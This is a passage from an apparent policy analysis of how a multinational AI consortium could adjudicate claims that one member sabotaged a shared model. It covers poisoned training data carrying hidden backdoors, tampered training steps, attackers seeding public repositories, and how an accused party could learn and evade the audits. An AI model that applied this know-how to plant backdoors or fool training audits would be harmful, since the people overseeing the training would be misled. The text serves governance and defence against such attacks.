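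In 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS published an anonymous official's claim that an American astronaut had drilled the hole. NASA denied it, and Gizmodo noted that the Russian space agency had offered no evidence. The Independent's *Missiles, ex-lovers, and mystery holes* reports that the Russian space agency finished its investigation that November and sent the findings to law enforcement without publishing them. NASA could ask for consultations but could not make Russia show its evidence to a neutral party.

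### From filing to decision

The following procedure is an illustration, and no government or organisation has adopted it. It assumes that the five members chose a list of judges and examiners before training began, that B sent out hashes during training, and that every engineer had a separate account. The time limits are guesses, except for the ten days for clarification, which come from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

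| Stage | Who must produce what | Standard | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | A: its test results and a list of the records B should keep | A specific reason to think the records matter | One judge, without hearing B first | 1 day |
| Clarification | B: a written explanation and a list of any missing records | None, because nobody makes a finding | A decides whether to continue | 10 days |
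| Inquiry | A: every test it ran, a signed statement of its doubts, and a bond | Evidence that an unbiased judge could find sufficient to investigate | The same judge, but two of the three uninvolved members can block it | 3 days |
| Panel report | B: its logs, data, code and checkpoints | No verdict, but the panel must state its error rates | The forensic panel | 14 days for an interim report, 60 for the final one |
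| Decision on responsibility | A: proof of all four claims. B: proof of any defence, such as committee approval | More likely than not for compensation, 95% for expulsion | Three judges | 45 days |
| Decision on costs | B: evidence that A knew the accusation was false or had no basis for it | Highly probable | The same three judges | 30 days |

A would wait at most 119 days (1 + 10 + 3 + 60 + 45) for a decision on responsibility and another 30 for a decision on costs, not counting appeals. ITER's mediation can take 90 days and produces only a recommendation.

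The three judges multiply the probabilities of the four claims and apply the standard to the result, not to each claim separately.

The panel can make mistakes too. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) considers a customer who hires an auditor to repeat a company's training, and accounts for the possibility that the auditor is corrupt or that a second auditor disagrees. In a consortium, either side should be able to have another team repeat a disputed step. Repeating it would take little time, because the procedure in *Verde* can narrow the disagreement to a single operation.

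The consortium pays for the inquiry, whatever the outcome. A gets its bond back unless the judges find that it abused the process.

### An altered step and a named employee

Suppose B trained the model with software that gives identical results on different kinds of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model, with 1.6 billion parameters, that the company Gensyn trained this way. Anyone can repeat any step of its training on one ordinary machine and check that the result matches exactly. Gensyn published a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps, so an examiner never has to replay more than 100 steps to check one.

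In B's case, the panel finds that step 620,001 doesn't follow from the declared data. When it adds the 300 suspicious examples and reruns the step, the hash matches B's. This proves the model is abnormal, and the content of the examples leaves little doubt that somebody added them deliberately. The logs show that an employee of B's computing agency loaded them from her own account. B suggests somebody stole her password but offers no evidence, and the building's entry records show that she was there that night.

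The judges might put abnormality at 99%, intent at 99%, identity at 93% and B's responsibility for her at 95%, with each figure assuming that the earlier claims are true. The probability of the whole accusation is then

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87.

A has proved all four claims to the standard for compensation, so B loses and has to pay, while A pays nothing. But 87% is too low for expulsion. A has not shown that B's government ordered the tampering, but it didn't need to, because the employee worked for B's own agency.

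If she had worked for a private contractor, A would have proved only the first three claims, and might have had to rely on the lesser charge that B failed to guard the computers.

### Poisoned data from three members

In this version, every step the panel repeats gives the right result. The 300 examples were in the declared data from the start, 100 each in datasets from Members B, C and D. All three members had signed hashes of their data, so nobody added the examples later.

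To find the poisoned training files, the panel might use a tool like CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. CodeTracer starts from one piece of bad code that a model wrote. An AI model summarises what is wrong with the code, a search finds training files with similar code, and the AI model then checks each of those files for the same flaw. For most of the attacks they tested, Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files.

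They also assume that whoever reports the bad code is honest. The panel can't assume that about A, so it should first reproduce the missing password check on its own copy of the model.

A file that resembles the bad code did not necessarily cause it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored each training example by how closely the change it would make to a model matched the change that would make the model's harmful answers more likely. The paper tested this on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in one model, but only 60.4% of the time in the other. Guessing would give 50%. Such scores could help the panel decide which files to leave out when it retrains the model to see whether the backdoor disappears.

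B might argue that the model isn't abnormal, because the agreed training produced exactly this model. The founding agreement should rule out this argument by limiting the agreed training to data without hidden triggers. A can then prove abnormality, and can prove intent because the examples are too similar to be an accident.

A can't prove the attacker's identity or state responsibility. B, C and D may all have copied the same public website, so finding the examples in all three datasets doesn't show that a government put them there. In the attack that Gao and colleagues study, the attacker plants code in public repositories and makes the repositories look popular so that developers will collect the code.

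A loses its case against B but pays nothing, because it had good reason to be suspicious. The members can still remove the examples and retrain from the last clean checkpoint. If the founding agreement requires members to screen the data they supply, B, C and D should share the cost. Otherwise, all five members should share it.

This outcome also creates a problem with voting, because C and D were uninvolved when they voted on the inquiry but now have a stake in the result. Only E is still neutral, so the judges should take over any decisions that would normally go to the uninvolved members.

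### Nothing found, and a secret source

Suppose instead that A's results disappear when the panel repeats its tests with new coding tasks. Scans find no trigger, and the training steps the panel samples all match. A says that an intelligence source confirmed the sabotage, but it refuses to give B a summary or let cleared experts see the evidence.

A has proved none of its four claims, so it loses, but the ruling should not declare B innocent.

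B may ask the judges to infer from A's refusal that the source doesn't exist. Suppose the other evidence makes it 20% likely that A is lying, or odds of 0.25. If a liar would always refuse and an honest accuser would refuse half the time, the refusal doubles the odds to 0.5. That makes it 33% likely that A is lying, which is far from "highly probable".

The judges should therefore return A's bond. They would decide differently if they also had strong evidence that A had invented its test results. B has still spent time and money on the inquiry, so the consortium should reimburse it from the common budget. A contributes only its normal share of that budget, but it should have to present new evidence before accusing B of the same thing again.

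### A powerful member may ignore the ruling

States have ignored international court rulings before. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid compensation.

A consortium can't force B to obey, but it can choose remedies that don't need B's cooperation. Before training, every member could deposit money where the judges can reach it. If B ignored a ruling, the judges could pay A from B's deposit. If copies of the checkpoints were kept in another member's territory, the others could also continue training without B.

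Leaving should be easier than it is under the ITER agreement. ITER's members could not give notice of withdrawal during its first ten years, and a member that leaves does not get back what it contributed to construction. On those terms, A might have to stay with a host that had sabotaged it or lose its investment. A consortium should let members leave immediately if the host ignores a ruling, and refund them from the host's deposit.

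This would still not be enough if B owned most of the chips. The other members could punish B only by giving up the computing power they joined to get, and B would know that. Distributed training would give them more leverage, if it works at the scale they need.

### Models may change faster than judges decide

Abecassis and colleagues include ITER among their precedents for an AI partnership, but they want the partnership to move faster than ITER. Even 119 days could be too long, because the members might have replaced the disputed model by then.

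The most urgent decisions come earlier, however. A judge can order B to preserve its records within a day. If the interim report confirms that the model is abnormal, the members can stop using it for sensitive work within 28 days. Compensation can wait, and a late ruling is still useful because the next model may use the same data and staff.

More seriously, collecting good evidence can slow training more than any group of states trying to reach the frontier would accept. Donaghy and colleagues report that their fully reproducible training was about five times slower than ordinary training. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 500 days, and if the cost rose in proportion, the $6.6 billion that the Oxford memo projects for a leading run would become $33 billion.

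*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests a method with less overhead, which uses settings that make a chip repeat its own calculations exactly. These settings added 13% to 50% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model. The examiner must use the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer, so the consortium would have to keep some of B's type of chip in another country. The paper tests only fine-tuning, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Repeating a run across thousands of chips may be harder.

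### B may learn what A can detect

B has to see A's evidence to answer it. If B is guilty, it will learn how A noticed the backdoor and can hide the next one better. B's ally C could also bring a weak accusation against B just to find out which tests the panel uses.

The best protection is to use checks that work even when B knows about them. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared two kinds on very small models. Statistical detectors, which look for unusual patterns in a training record, could not tell fabricated records from honest ones if the fabricated records copied genuine statistics. Repeating randomly chosen segments of the training still exposed them. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and the panel repeats *k* of them, it catches at least one with a probability of at least

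1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If 10% of the segments are fabricated and the panel repeats 20, the probability that it repeats at least one fabricated segment is about 88%. B gains almost nothing from knowing the method, as long as it commits to its records before anyone draws the segments. In the experiments, the two checks together wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, so failing them should lead to an inquiry rather than a verdict.

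Random checks are less likely to catch tampering that affects only a few steps. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual statistics. When the cheating involved a changed learning rate, this method took 49% or 67% less time than uniform sampling to reach the same chance of selecting an altered step, but it took 38% more time when the cheating consisted of skipped steps that looked normal. If B knew which statistics the panel used, it could make its altered steps look normal too, so the panel should always choose some steps uniformly at random.

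Repeating the steps also requires access to the model's internal state and training data, so the panel should do this work itself and not give the files to A.

None of this helps if B declares the poisoned data openly, as in the second ending. The members would have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, like A's tests on grid requests. A could give all its tests to the panel and let B see only the ones the panel relied on. But B has to be able to repeat those tests, so after the hearing A should assume that the tests B has seen will not catch it again.
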